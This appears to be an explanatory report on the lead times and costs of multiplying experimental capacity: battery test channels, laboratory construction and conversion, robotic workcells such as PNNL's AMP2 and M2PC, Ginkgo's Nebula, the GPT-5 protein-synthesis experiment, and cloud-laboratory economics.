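# How quickly laboratories and pilot plants can be multiplied, and at what cost

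## Experimental capacity and the steps in adding it

Experimental capacity is the number of experiments of a given kind that a set of facilities can run at once or in a given period. The facilities might be battery laboratories, floors of pipetting robots or small trial chemical plants. An owner can increase capacity by using existing facilities more intensively, for instance by running them through the night, or by adding new ones. Replicating a facility means building a second one with the same instruments and procedures, and training its staff in the same skills, so that results from the two can be combined. This avoids much of the design work because the owner already knows which equipment works.

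The usual reason for copying a laboratory is that it has more ideas worth testing than it can test. A second, identical one can halve the wait, but only once it opens and only if the tests do not depend on one another's results. Both conditions matter more than they did a few years ago. AI systems can now produce hypotheses much faster than laboratories can check them, and forecasts of AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, depend partly on how fast laboratories could catch up.

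### Duration, throughput and serial depth

Adding test channels lets a battery laboratory test more cells at once, but it does not shorten each test. A test channel is a circuit that charges and discharges a cell, in a lifetime test until the cell has lost a set share of its capacity. *Predicting the impact of formation protocols on battery lifetime immediately after manufacturing* (Weng, Mohtat and colleagues, 2022) compares a fast and a slow version of formation, the first controlled charging of a new cell in the factory, using forty small lithium-ion cells built for the study. Cycling the cells until less than half of their capacity remained took three to four months. Testing them ten at a time would have taken a year or more, but even four hundred channels would not have reduced the time below three to four months.

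In round numbers, the duration of a single experiment is three months, and the capacity is forty tests at once, one per channel. Throughput is the number of experiments completed per week or year, here 160 a year. Serial depth is the number of rounds of experiments that must run one after another because each depends on the last. Weng and colleagues chose both versions of formation in advance, so their serial depth was one. A laboratory that waits for those results before choosing its next recipe has a serial depth of two and needs at least six months to get an answer, however many channels it has.

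Suppose a research programme needs 120 such tests. How long it takes depends on the channels and on the rounds:

| Test channels | All 120 tests independent | Four rounds of 30, each planned from the last |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 months | 36 months |
| 30 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 120 | 3 months | 12 months |
| 1,200 | 3 months | 12 months |

Going from ten channels to thirty helps both programmes equally. Beyond thirty, the programme with dependent rounds gains nothing, because its staff are then waiting for batteries to wear out rather than for a free channel.

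A laboratory with spare capacity can reduce the serial depth by testing in advance every recipe that the next round might call for, but the number of tests rises steeply. If each round picks one of thirty options, covering two rounds at once takes 30 × 30 = 900 tests, and covering all four takes 810,000. That many tests would be absurd for batteries, but less so for small, quick experiments. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week on plates the size of an index card, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* Even then, researchers must be able to list the options beforehand, and a surprising result often suggests one they hadn't listed.

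Extra channels also make results more certain by letting a laboratory test more cells at once. Weng and colleagues tested ten cells in each group, where published studies often use three or fewer, and could show with confidence that the fast-formed cells lasted over a hundred cycles longer. Ten cells were still too few to show whether fast formation also made lifetimes vary more.

The three months can be cut only by shortening the test, because buying more test channels does not speed up the testing of any single cell. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, trained a model on public data from small cylindrical cells and used it to predict the lives of 123 large cells of other designs. The model needed only the first fifty charging cycles from about half of the cells, and its predictions were off by 7.2% on average. Zhang and colleagues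 estimate that the evaluation takes 33 days, compared with 1,333 days under ordinary industrial practice.

Such shortcuts do not always carry over to new batteries. Weng and colleagues tried an established predictor that uses the first hundred cycles, and on their cells it was not significantly more accurate than guessing the average. Their own predictor, a resistance measurement that takes seconds, roughly halved the error, but they warn that the relation may reverse for silicon or lithium-metal electrodes. So a laboratory with a new chemistry probably has to run some full-length tests before it can rely on the short one.

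Long tests are also hard on researchers. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the robotic A-Lab in Berkeley, told Scientific American that people stop engaging with a question when they must wait three months for an answer, and that getting answers quickly changes the questions they ask.

### Laboratory, pilot plant and production plant

Researchers use a laboratory to find out whether something works at all. Chemists there work with grams of material, change the set-up from day to day and throw away most of the product.

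A pilot plant is a small working version of a chemical or biological process, which engineers build to learn how the process behaves beyond laboratory scale. A vessel ten times as wide, deep and tall holds a thousand times as much liquid but has only a hundred times as much wall to carry off the heat, so a reaction that stayed cool in a flask can overheat uncontrollably in a tank. Stirring also becomes less even, and when the plant recycles its solvents for weeks, impurities can build up that a short experiment would not reveal. The semiconductor equivalent is a pilot line, a small production line on which manufacturers develop and test processes before volume production.

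A production plant makes goods for sale, so its managers want the same output every day, and each experiment on the line reduces that output. It therefore adds little experimental capacity, however good its equipment. When a research programme has to pass from laboratory to pilot plant, doubling the laboratories without expanding the pilot plant can leave more candidates waiting at the pilot plant, so the overall queue gets no shorter.

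### From the decision to the first valid result

Lead time is the time from the decision to add capacity, or from an order, to first usable operation. It covers both an instrument maker's delivery time and the years that a whole laboratory may take. The table below lists the steps for a laboratory or pilot plant, with a schedule in months invented for illustration.

| Step | What happens | Waits for | Months needed | Earliest dates (month) |
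|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money and site | The owner raises funds and secures a place | – | 3 | 0–3 |
| Design | Engineers lay out rooms, power and ventilation, and specify the equipment | Money and site | 5 | 3–8 |
| Permits | Authorities approve the building and the work in it | Design | 4 | 8–12 |
| Construction | Builders put up or refit the building | Permits | 10 | 12–22 |
| Equipment orders | Makers build and ship the instruments | Design | 12 | 8–20 |
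| Staffing | The owner hires and trains operators | Money and site | 8 | 3–11 |
| Installation | Fitters place and connect the instruments | Construction, equipment orders | 2 | 22–24 |
| Commissioning and qualification | Engineers make the equipment work, then document that it meets its specification | Installation, staffing | 3 | 24–27 |
| First reproducible result | Staff repeat a three-month battery test from the old laboratory and get the same answer | Commissioning and qualification | 3 | 27–30 |

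The steps add up to fifty months of work, but the laboratory can produce its first valid result after thirty because some steps overlap. Manufacturers can assemble instruments during construction, and hiring can go on during design. The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that sets a project's shortest possible duration. Here it consists of funding, design, permits, construction, installation, commissioning and the first result, which take 3 + 5 + 4 + 10 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 30 months. Equipment orders can slip by two months, and staffing by thirteen, without delaying the first result.

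Spending money to shorten a step saves time only if the step is on the critical path, and only until another chain of steps becomes the longest. If the owner pays the makers to deliver six months sooner, the instruments sit in their crates for eight months instead of two. If the owner finds an empty building that needs three months' work instead of ten, the builders finish at month 15, but the instruments still arrive at month 20. The first result comes at month 28, only two months sooner, although the building work took seven months less. To gain the other five months, the owner has to order the instruments at month 3, before the engineers have finished the design, and accept that some may be the wrong ones. The building and instruments are then both ready at month 15, and the first result comes at month 23.

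In the battery programme, a laboratory with ten channels needs 36 months for four dependent rounds of thirty tests. A second, identical laboratory available from the first day would cut this to 24 months, a saving of twelve. If the owner only decides to build it that day, the original thirty-month schedule makes it available at month 30, when twenty tests remain. The programme then ends at month 33, a saving of only three months. Any formula for the time saved therefore has to include lead time and the number of dependent rounds as well as the number of channels.

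### The backlog of untested ideas

How much this matters in practice depends on how long the queues are, and until recently the evidence was mostly anecdotal. *AI in Science*, published in September 2026 by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, is an attempt to measure how AI is affecting research. The team came mainly from Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The study combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific AI models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain.

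About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. They reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and Codreanu and colleagues found that most of the saved time went back into research. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reported that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, toward stages such as physical experiments and data collection. Asked what held their work back most, 24% named physical experiments and data collection, the most common answer, and in the physical sciences and engineering 30% did. Those shares come from DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, which adds a hypothetical example. A group that had ten good ideas a month and could test eight of them now has a hundred and can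 test ten, which leaves ninety untested.

The survey is decent evidence that queues are lengthening for more scientists than they are shortening for, but weak evidence for more detailed claims. The scientists came from online panels, so, as Hall notes, it may include too many frequent users of AI. The backlog figures show whether a list of ideas grew or shrank but not by how much, so growth from five ideas to six counts the same as growth from five to five hundred. Physical experiments and data collection were the main constraint for 24% of the scientists, so a new laboratory would not relieve the main constraint for about three quarters of them.

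The survey also did not measure whether the waiting ideas are any good. Codreanu acknowledged this to Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, but he suspects that many deserve a test. One small experiment supports him. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. He picked two drugs, and the company's AI agent Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of the agent's picks blocked the scarring, while neither of his showed any benefit. The sample is only five drugs, and the account comes from the agent's developer. Still, the cell tests were needed to find out which picks worked.

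Records of how scientists use AI are consistent with it speeding up desk work more than laboratory work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with the company's own model. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), researchers hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks that rated lowest for AI ability, which include most physical work. The same study includes scenarios, not meant as forecasts, in which output in statistics and computer science rises as much as 15- or 16-fold once AI does every non-physical step. Laboratory fields have less room for such gains. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* calculates that if reading the literature and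 forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%.

That arithmetic assumes the other 95% stays the same, which some researchers dispute. Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for scientific reasoning, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are "not throughput-limited; they are intelligence-limited". A better idea can make whole rounds of experiments unnecessary. Google DeepMind gives the example of José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose team had spent nearly ten years working out how certain drug-resistant bacteria pass on their resistance. Before the team published its answer, he put the problem to the company's Co-Scientist agent, which returned five explanations within two days, with the team's own at the top. The company says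 an early hint of that kind would have saved the team years. The team would have needed fewer rounds of experiments and no new laboratory, though somebody would still have had to test the explanation at the bench.

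## Laboratory buildings: new construction and converted space

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, in Richland, Washington, is adding two robotic laboratories for studying microbes. It put the first, AMP2, in an existing room and has just broken ground on a new building for the second, M2PC. Both belong to the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory (EMSL), a facility on the same campus that outside scientists can apply to use. Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company, supplies the robots for both, so comparing them shows fairly directly how much a new building adds to cost and lead time.

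AMP2 is a workcell, a group of instruments linked by robots so that samples pass between them without human handling. It grows and tests microbes that cannot live in oxygen and has 14 robots and 18 instruments, according to Soufi (2025), in *Ginkgo Joins Genesis Project to Build a $47 Million Autonomous Robot Lab*. Each robot arm sits on a standard cart with an instrument and a stretch of magnetic track, and engineers join the carts into larger systems. The workcell fits in an 1,800-square-foot laboratory.

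Ginkgo Bioworks' *Accelerating Microbial Research for the Bioeconomy with the Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory* (2025) announced the $4.66 million contract on 30 July 2025. The US energy secretary opened AMP2 on 4 December, and Rickey, in *Department of Energy, PNNL Partner to Power the Nation's Bioeconomy*, expected it to start work by January, about five months after the announcement. The full lead time was longer, because EMSL had already run a competition for the contract and worked on the design with Ginkgo. Most researchers have to wait another year, since AMP2 serves only the Genesis Mission, a federal AI programme, through 2026 and opens to other proposals in 2027 (Visick, 2025, *AI takes center stage in PNNL's new biotech lab*).

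M2PC will have 97 robots and more than 100 instruments. EMSL's *Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC)* lists the facility's size as 30,800 square feet and its opening to users as fiscal 2029 (October 2028 to September 2029). The earlier dates in the table come from the Department of Energy's budget request, *Biological and Environmental Research*. The target for finishing the building comes from the request for bids, in Sweetspot's *RFP for PNNL Microbial Molecular Phenotyping Capability (M2PC) Facility Design/Build Construction*.

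| Stage of M2PC | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual design | 28 April 2021 (department approves the need) | 30 June 2022 | 14 |
| Choice of approach and cost range | 30 June 2022 | 15 February 2024 | 19.5 |
| Preliminary design, reviews, approval to build | 15 February 2024 | 2 September 2025 | 18.5 |
| Contracts and final design | 2 September 2025 | 20 October 2026 (groundbreaking) | 13.5 |
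| Construction | 20 October 2026 | 11 May 2028 (target) | 18.5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 11 May 2028 | Fiscal 2029 (target) | 4.5–16.5 |

Construction takes about a year and a half of a schedule of at least seven years. Design, review and approval took up the five and a half years before groundbreaking. The last stages could also be delayed. The department's own date for the start of operation is the last quarter of 2031, by which time M2PC must have shown that it can run at least 500 experiments a week.

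### What the new building adds

EMSL already had the room for AMP2, so it could go almost straight to buying and installing equipment. For M2PC, it had to take a building through the department's approval stages. Before the last approval, an outside committee reviewed the project's documents and another team made its own estimate of cost and risk. Congress also funds the project in annual instalments. It had provided $48 million for design and construction by fiscal 2026, and the department has asked for $35 million for 2027 and expects to need $34 million after that. A private company with the cash could skip some of these steps and overlap others.

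An earlier building on the same campus suggests that design and construction can go faster. In January 2019, PNNL (2019) announced a $64.2 million contract to design and build an energy research laboratory, and the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business reported that it was expected to open in 2021. The laboratory was to be 110,000 to 145,000 square feet, at least three times the size of M2PC. M2PC needs three to four years from the award of its contracts in late 2025.

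The robots also account for part of that time. Ginkgo Bioworks' four-year contract to design, build and integrate M2PC's automation would run to late 2029 (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2025). Even if EMSL had owned an empty building of the right size, it could not have opened M2PC in five months. A suitable building would probably have saved most of the planning time, but the opening date would then have depended on the automation schedule.

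The next table compares costs. The figure for M2PC's building, $30 million, is the limit that EMSL's operator set in the request for bids. ConstructConnect describes it as the price the winner would receive, so bidders competed on what they could offer for that amount.

| | AMP2 | M2PC |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 1,800 sq ft, existing | 30,800 sq ft, new |
| Robots | 14 | 97 |
| Automation contract | $4.66 million | up to $47 million |
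| Automation per robot | $333,000 | up to $485,000 |
| Building contract | none | $30 million |
| Automation and building, per robot | $333,000 | up to $794,000 |
| Automation and building, per sq ft | $2,600 | up to $2,500 |

The cost per square foot is nearly the same only because AMP2 packs its robots more tightly, at 129 square feet per robot compared with 318 in M2PC. M2PC's robots cost more apiece, probably because they serve more expensive instruments, including mass spectrometers, which identify molecules by weight. M2PC's full budget is $122 million, or about $1.26 million per robot. More than a third of that budget is for design work, contingency and other costs outside the two contracts. At the minimum of 500 experiments a week, the budget works out to $244,000 per weekly experiment. At M2PC's goal of 2,000 a week, it would be $61,000.

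Seven copies of AMP2 would have 98 robots, cost about $33 million and need 12,600 square feet of existing laboratory. They would not replace M2PC, which will also handle microbes that need air and will carry samples from the first culture to chemical analysis without a break. But an owner who mainly wants more of the tests AMP2 already runs would get them years sooner by copying it, if the laboratory space already exists.

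### Why laboratories cost more than offices

Ventilation is the main reason. An office can recirculate most of its air, but a laboratory that handles vapours or microbes usually has to blow its air outdoors and replace it with heated or cooled fresh air. A fume hood, a ventilated cabinet for work with harmful vapours, removes 1,350 cubic metres of air an hour if its opening is 1.5 metres wide and half a metre high and it draws air in at half a metre per second. That is ten times the air in a room of 45 square metres with a three-metre ceiling. Each extra hood therefore requires bigger fans, ducts and chillers, and an ordinary office building may not have enough height between its floors for the ducts.

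Other services add to the cost. Freezers and incubators need backup power, because an outage of a few hours can destroy years of samples. Chemical and biological waste needs its own drains, treatment or storage. Gases need pipes and leak detectors, and flammable gases also need rooms built to contain an accident. Sensitive microscopes need a stiff floor, because nearby footsteps can blur the image. These requirements slow both design and construction. Engineers cannot size the ducts and cables until they know which instruments will go where, and a late change of instrument can force them to redo the work.

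Lab Design News' *Understanding Key Cost Drivers for Lab Construction Projects in 2026 and Beyond* attributes about half of laboratory construction costs to mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems, and only 15% to 20% to the structure. It gives these American averages for fitting out the interior, without equipment or design fees:

| Type of laboratory | Cost per sq ft |
|---|---|
| Biology with low- or moderate-risk organisms (biosafety levels 1 and 2) | $700–800 |
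| Chemistry | $800 |
| Organisms that can cause serious disease when inhaled (biosafety level 3) | $1,000–1,300 |
| Animal housing | $1,000–1,300 |
| Gene and cell therapy | $1,100–1,400 |

*Life Sciences Fit Out Cost Guide* (Ungles, D'Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives a second, fairly similar estimate, an average of $741 per square foot across nine types of space in six American markets. M2PC, which will work at biosafety level 2, comes to $974 per square foot with the structure included, or $870 if the building has 34,500 square feet, the minimum in the request for bids. Large public laboratories can cost far more. New York State is building one in Albany with 663,000 square feet for $1.7 billion (Singsit, 2026, *Construction begins on $1.7bn Wadsworth Center lab in New York*), or about $2,560 per square foot.

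If the structure is at most a fifth of the cost, an owner who gets an empty shell for nothing still has to pay for the other four fifths. University projects in Texas bear this out. The Texas Higher Education Coordinating Board's *Project Construction Cost Analysis* (2026) gives benchmarks for projects that started between 2019 and 2025, each set one standard deviation above the average, so they are high-side figures:

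| | New construction, per sq ft | Renovation, per sq ft |
|---|---|---|
| Office | $666 | $302 |
| General laboratory | $854 | $883 |

Renovating a laboratory costs about as much as building a new one, whereas renovating an office costs less than half as much as building one. Converting a building into laboratories should therefore save time rather than money.

### How long new buildings take

The Census Bureau's *Average Number of Months from Start to Completion for Private Nonresidential Construction* covers American projects completed in 2024 and 2025. It has no category for laboratories, but building type affects construction time much less than project value does. The last column below shows how much laboratory space each sum would pay to fit out at $741 per square foot.

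| Value of project | All types, months | Offices, months | Education, months | Laboratory fit-out it would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 to $1 million | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 340–1,350 sq ft |
| $1–3 million | 8.6 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 1,350–4,050 sq ft |
| $3–5 million | 11.5 | 11.3 | 9.5 | 4,050–6,750 sq ft |
| $5–10 million | 13.6 | 12.3 | 15.2 | 6,750–13,500 sq ft |
| $10–100 million | 18.8 | 18.0 | 20.5 | 13,500–135,000 sq ft |
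| $100 million or more | 28.2 | 28.8 | 34.4 | over 135,000 sq ft |

M2PC's target of about 18.5 months for a $30 million building is almost exactly average. Recent schedules for other government laboratories are somewhat longer. The federal ocean agency NOAA allowed about 700 days from contract to completion for a 24,000-square-foot addition in Washington State. In Denver, officials broke ground in June 2026 on a $228 million food safety laboratory that must contain dangerous organisms, according to Lab Design News' *GSA and FDA Break Ground on $228M BSL-3 Food Safety Lab*. They expect to finish it in early 2029, after more than two and a half years of construction.

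These figures count from the start of construction, and planning typically takes about as long again. *Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects* (Millar, Oliner and Sichel, 2012) tracked more than 80,000 American offices, shops, hotels and warehouses from the hiring of an architect to the start of construction. Planning took 17 months on average. Weighted by cost, the average was more than 28 months, because expensive projects tended to take longer to plan. Planning times also grew by three to four months between 1999 and 2010, apparently in part because regulators examined proposals more closely. Extending an existing building shortened planning by only about a month. M2PC, an extension on the north side of EMSL, gained no obvious advantage from being one.

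More recent data show a shorter planning period for large projects. Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein (2024), in *On Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags*, used a similar source with about 260,000 projects up to 2022. When projects were weighted by cost, planning and construction each took about a year and a half. The researchers found that developers abandon almost 40% of projects by value during planning but finish over 99% of those that reach construction. A forecast that counts announced laboratories as future capacity will therefore be too high unless construction has already started.

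Economists who study factories have usually found that a new plant takes around two years. Koeva Brooks (2000), in *The Facts About Time-to-Build*, collected newspaper and trade journal reports on new plants and found an average of about two years in most industries, in booms and recessions alike. Only 9% of the firms delayed or abandoned their projects. Her figures look better than those of Glancy and colleagues largely because she measures from a company's announcement of a plant, when it has already done part of the planning and dropped its weaker ideas. Millar and colleagues review Mayer's survey of industrial plants in 1960, which found 7 months of planning and 15 of construction. They also cite Krainer's 1968 estimate of two to three years from a board's approval to completion. These figures show little sign that builders have become faster in sixty years.

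Researchers disagree about whether bigger projects take longer. Koeva Brooks found that size generally made no difference, perhaps because her sample of plants built by listed companies spanned too narrow a range of sizes to show the effect. The Census figures show a clear increase in construction time with size. Fernandes and Rigato (2025), in *K Wasn't Built in a Day*, also found an increase in large Indian projects, from steel plants to office blocks. A project 1% larger took 0.18% longer, which implies that one ten times as large takes 10^0.18, or about 1.5, times as long. Building a large laboratory therefore delays the first result less than its size suggests, though several small ones started together would still open sooner if there were enough builders.

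Half of the Indian projects finished within two and a half years, but delays stretched one in ten to ten years or more. An American laboratory costing between $10 million and $100 million takes about three years to plan and build (a year and a half of planning and 19 months of construction), before anyone commissions an instrument. The invented schedule in the previous section allowed only 22 months for the same steps, so it describes a fast project.

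### Fitting out existing space

The time an owner saves by using an existing building depends on what is already inside. AMP2 went into a working laboratory and needed little more than its own equipment. An empty shell needs nearly everything that makes a laboratory expensive. Fitting out 10,000 square feet at $741 per square foot costs $7.4 million, and American projects of that value take an average of about 14 months to build. Fitting out an area the size of M2PC would cost about $23 million, and projects of that value average 19 months, no faster than the new building. The Census averages cover every kind of construction, so interior work alone may go somewhat faster. Still, a shell probably saves the most time in planning, because the owner doesn't have to find a site or design a structure, and may need fewer permits.

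Dividing the space also saves time. Fitting out three suites of 10,000 square feet at once, with a separate crew in each, could take about 14 months rather than 19. The first suite could open even sooner if all the crews started there. Factory-made modules are another way to overlap the work.

The fastest way to add a lot of capacity is therefore to rent laboratories that other tenants have fitted out and left. Such space has recently been available in the American market. Ungles and colleagues report that new leasing has risen 31% since early 2024, which they take as a sign that tenants are absorbing newly vacant space. Fit-out costs fell 2.9% in a year, partly because contractors were competing hard for work, even though wages rose 4% to 5%. This suggests that an owner could find rooms and builders now, but that the supply of rooms is shrinking.

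The best places to look are Boston, the San Francisco Bay Area and San Diego, which the property firm JLL ranks as the top three American life-science markets. How much capacity they could take before anyone had to build depends on the area that stands empty. In a market with 20 million square feet of laboratories, every five percentage points of vacancy amount to a million square feet. The two Richland projects give a rough idea of what would fit into that:

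| | Built like AMP2 | Built like M2PC |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | 60% of the area is usable as laboratory rooms | The whole area has M2PC's mix of rooms |
| Copies per million sq ft | 333 | 32 |
| Robots | about 4,700 | about 3,100 |
| Cost of the automation | $1.6 billion | up to $1.5 billion |

Thirty-two copies of M2PC would run between 16,000 and 64,000 experiments a week if each met M2PC's targets. Filling even one million square feet would take more than thirty times as many robots as M2PC, whose automation contract runs for four years. For routine biology, robots, instruments and trained staff would probably run short well before rooms did.

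That conclusion does not hold for every kind of experiment. Work with dangerous airborne organisms needs sealed rooms and special exhaust systems, which most vacant laboratories lack, and adding them raises the fit-out cost to $1,000–$1,300 per square foot. Large chemical reactors need taller ceilings, stronger floors and more fire protection than a former biotechnology office has. Owners who need such facilities may have to construct a new building and should expect that to take three years or more.

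## Laboratory robots and cloud laboratories

After finding a room, a laboratory's owner still has to install the machines and get them to run the right experiments. Ginkgo has added fifty robot carts to its own laboratory in about three weeks, but automating a single unfamiliar procedure can take an engineer just as long.

### One plate's route through a workcell

The core of a biology workcell is usually a liquid handler, a machine that moves measured amounts of liquid between containers. An arm or a track carries the containers to other instruments, such as an incubator, which keeps samples at a set temperature, and a plate reader, which measures how much light they absorb or give off. Scheduling software controls which sample goes to which instrument and when. The usual container is a plastic plate with 96 or 384 wells, each holding a separate small experiment.

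The table follows one plate through Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston, with details from *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues. They had OpenAI's model GPT-5 design mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in an extract of broken-up cells rather than in living ones. Each plate held 78 mixtures, with four copies of each, plus controls.

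| Step | Machine | What can go wrong or cause a wait |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same salts and buffer to every well | Bulk dispenser | People must first prepare and load the liquids |
| Add different ingredients to each well | Acoustic dispenser, which moves droplets with sound | Some liquids form solids or are too concentrated to dispense accurately |
| Add DNA and reference proteins | Liquid handler | Another job may be using the machine |
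| Add cell extract and shake for 30 seconds | Bulk dispenser | The plate may have to queue behind newer plates |
| Check that the extract went in | Plate reader | A dispensing fault may show up only now |
| Keep at 30°C for 20 hours | Incubator | On busy days, plates stay for up to 30 hours |
| Dilute with salt solution | Bulk dispenser | The plate needs this machine for a third time |
| Measure the protein | Second plate reader | Another job may be using the machine |

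The plate spends most of its time in the incubator, so faster robot arms would hardly shorten the experiment. Delays can change the result, though, because a mixture that has reacted for 30 hours is not strictly comparable with one that has reacted for 20. From the fourth round on, Smith and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5 the actual incubation times. The liquids caused more trouble at first. Copies of the same mixture on one plate often differed by more than 40%, until Ginkgo's staff reduced the typical variation to 17% by diluting some ingredients and replacing others that formed solids.

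Ginkgo's scheduler accepts a new job only if each instrument the job needs will be free at the right time (Ginkgo Bioworks, 2026, investor call). One scarce instrument can hold up a job while dozens of others stand idle, so an owner may gain more from a second one of that instrument than from a whole second workcell.

### What the robots cost

A university group can build a small robotic laboratory for less than $100,000. Researchers at the University of Chicago did so with a system that makes thin metal films. It heats metal in a vacuum so that the vapour settles on a surface, measures the film and chooses the settings for the next attempt. Such prices usually cover the parts but not the months researchers spend assembling them.

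Commercial systems cost far more. A liquid handler typically costs $40,000 to $100,000 and a general-purpose robot arm $25,000 to $35,000, but AMP2, the smaller of the two Richland laboratories, cost $4.66 million, or $333,000 per robot. The difference pays for other instruments, carts, track, software and installation. The best available price for a large autonomous laboratory, in which software also chooses some of the experiments, is the $47 million for M2PC's automation, on which Ginkgo has begun work, according to Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo provides an update on its second quarter financial results* (2026). That is up to $485,000 per robot, which shows no sign of a bulk discount.

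### Ginkgo's Boston laboratory

Ginkgo's own laboratory, Nebula, has grown quickly. In November 2025, Ginkgo expected that it would soon have 46 major instruments on 36 carts, according to Ginkgo Bioworks' *Ginkgo provides an update on its third quarter financial results*. It had more than 50 carts by the following March, according to Hoodline's *Boston Biotech Ginkgo Dumps Benches For Robot Labs And Cloud Cash* (2026), and 105 by August. Ginkgo estimates that the equipment takes up a third of the space it would need in a laboratory where people walk between the machines. If the carts stand as close together as AMP2's, they fill about 13,500 square feet.

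Installing fifty of those carts took about three weeks, including the time to connect them and fix software faults that appeared at the larger scale. Ginkgo Bioworks had built the carts in advance and already had the room, so the full lead time was longer.

Ginkgo Bioworks may also have owned many of the instruments already. It spent $4.6 million on all property and equipment in the first half of 2026. Even if it spent all of that on the fifty carts, each would have cost only $91,000, less than a fifth of M2PC's price per robot. Ginkgo also plans to move most of its work from manual laboratories to Nebula this year. If it is moving its old instruments too, part of the expansion comes from using them for more hours a day, and a buyer starting with nothing would probably pay more and wait longer.

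Scientists submit about 30 different protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, to Nebula on an average day. Counting repeats, Nebula runs more than 100 protocols a day, or over 700 a week. A protocol run may not correspond to one experiment, but M2PC's minimum of 500 experiments a week looks realistic for a similar number of robots. Its goal of 2,000 would need much higher throughput than Nebula has now.

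In September 2026, the drug company Novo agreed to buy a Ginkgo laboratory for its new research site in Waltham, Massachusetts. Chowdhry notes in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site* that Novo had previously paid Ginkgo to do research for it. Novo's own scientists will now use the laboratory's robots directly.

### The OpenAI–Ginkgo protein experiment

The protein project is one of the largest published tests of an AI model connected to a robotic laboratory. GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and the model used the results to design the next batch. Over six months, Smith and colleagues tested about 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates, 480 of them in the six main rounds. They used a fluorescent test protein that is easy to measure, and cut the cost of making a gram of it by 40%, from a previous best of $698 to $422.

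Six consecutive 20-hour incubations take five days. Even at two full days in the laboratory per round, the six rounds would have taken twelve days, but they took six months. The first round alone filled 146 plates, on machines that Ginkgo also used for other work. Staff also spent time reformulating the liquids, buying extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, and improving the DNA and the cell extract. The first three rounds took about four months and the last three took two, with almost the same number of plates in each half, so the pace doubled as the team solved these problems. A second set of robots would have shortened the wait for machines but not the reformulation.

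The saving is harder to interpret because the two costs were not measured side by side. The $698 is based on another group's published figures, and the $422 on reactions that staff ran by hand in small tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen than in a plate. The winning mixture made 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the robots' 384-well plates. Another mixture cost slightly more, at $430 per gram, but made two and a half times as much protein in the plates. The robots helped narrow down thousands of candidates, but the final ranking needed slower tests.

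GPT-5's contribution is also difficult to isolate. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when the model first had internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record, but Ginkgo's improved DNA and cell extract also came into use in that round. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, a standard laboratory test detected only six. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) warns that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that people still had to handle the ingredients and improve the procedure.

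### Cloud laboratories and the cost of idle machines

A cloud laboratory lets customers operate its instruments remotely through software. The owner hopes to spread the cost of expensive machines over many customers, none of whom could use them full-time alone. At Emerald Cloud Lab, an American company, customers write experiments as commands. Software controls the instruments, and technicians load the samples and carry them between instruments.

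The cloud laboratory business has proved difficult. Transcriptic, which started in 2012, merged with a microscopy company to become Strateos, which closed in 2023. Emerald has survived, and Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh chose it as a partner for a $40 million cloud laboratory on the same model. The university announced the laboratory in August 2021 and expected to open it in 2022, but it did not open until 2024.

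Whether such a laboratory can pay its way depends mostly on utilization, the share of its capacity that customers use. Suppose a workcell costs as much as AMP2, its owner writes it off over five years, and staff, rent and maintenance bring the fixed cost to $2 million a year. It can process 50 plates a day, or 18,250 a year, and each plate uses $50 of materials. Then

cost per plate = $2,000,000 ÷ (utilization × 18,250) + $50.

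The last column of the table estimates the average time a job waits for the busiest instrument. It uses the simplest queueing model, in which jobs arrive at random and vary in length. The average wait is u ÷ (1 − u) times the average job length, where u is the instrument's utilization.

| Utilization | Plates a year | Cost per plate | Average wait, in job lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,825 | $1,146 | 0.1 |
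| 25% | 4,563 | $488 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 9,125 | $269 | 1 |
| 80% | 14,600 | $187 | 4 |
| 95% | 17,338 | $165 | 19 |

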